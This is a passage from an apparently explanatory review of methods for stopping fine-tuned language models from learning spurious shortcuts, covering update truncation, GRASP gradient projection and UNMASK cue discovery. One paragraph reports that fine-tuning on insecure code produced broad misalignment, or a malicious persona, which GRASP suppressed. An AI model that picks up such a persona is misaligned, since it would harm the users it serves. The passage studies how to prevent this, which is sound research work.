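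Each component responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u, and the components are ordered from largest to smallest strength σ. The software keeps only the strongest components and adds them to the original weights, without retraining. The idea is that fine-tuning puts the main task into the strong components and less prominent regularities, including shortcuts, into the weaker ones.

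Sun and Troitskii tested three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four classification tasks. Truncation reduced the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 23% to 68% in all 12 combinations, and accuracy fell by less than two points. Their abstract mentions a reduction of up to five times, but 68% is about three times. Removing random components or the strongest ones worked less well, so the order of removal seems to matter.

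But they chose how much of the update to discard by finding the setting with the smallest gap, which can't be measured without group labels. A developer without such labels could still truncate the update but wouldn't know where to stop. The method also assumes that the original model is a good fallback. In a test where a marker perfectly predicted the sentiment of film reviews, fine-tuning reduced accuracy on balanced data from 88% to about 51%. Truncation brought it back to 87%, but only by undoing almost all the fine-tuning.

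Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own method, GRASP, looks for the shortcut at the opposite end. It fine-tunes the model once with LoRA, a method that restricts the update to a small number of components, and assumes that the strongest component represents the spurious factor. It then starts again from the original model and removes that component from every gradient g:

g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

Here ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how far the gradient points along the component. The model keeps what it had already learned in that direction but can't easily learn more. On the insecure-code task, misalignment fell to 0.0% and the coding score was 92.3%, both better than CAFT's results. In another test, fine-tuning on right-leaning financial advice raised the share of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%. With GRASP, the share rose only to 39.7%.

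The two methods don't necessarily contradict each other. Every example of insecure code reflects a malicious persona, while word overlap helps with only some examples. The kinds of fine-tuning also differ, and Sun and Troitskii found that LoRA updates did not give the same benefit as their truncated updates. But a developer facing an unknown shortcut can't tell from these results whether to remove the strongest or the weakest components. If the strongest component represents the task, GRASP would block some of what the model should learn. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly met their assumptions, and they suggest inspecting the component and using subject knowledge to decide whether to remove it, which requires a single human judgement.

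*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) replaces the human annotator with a language model, which reads training texts and proposes cues as short computer programs, such as a test for "never" in the hypothesis. Statistical tests discard cues that don't predict a label. Another model then edits texts to remove each remaining cue without changing their meaning, and the software checks whether the classifier's prediction shifts. The cues that pass define groups for Deep Feature Reweighting or another correction.

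The check on the classifier ruled out some of the cues. BERT used nine of the ten cues in an inference dataset, and RoBERTa used six. In toxic comment detection, where the spurious cue was the mention of certain identities, the method raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Hand-labelled groups gave 70.1% in a published result, so the automatic groups worked about as well. In an audit of 100 edited texts, 94 had kept their correct label.

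UNMASK can probably replace much of the search for cues and most of the labelling of individual texts, as long as a short program can detect the cue. It can't find shortcuts based on topic or style that a short program can't detect. It recovered six of the eight identity categories in the toxicity data but missed "male" and "female".

It also can't determine which features are relevant to the task. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first stages to a collection of preferred and rejected assistant answers, and found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals were linked to people's preferences. Length is often a spurious cue. But when a user asks for help with a crime, the refusal may be what the developers want and the apology may be incidental. A person still has to decide which of these features the reward model should learn.
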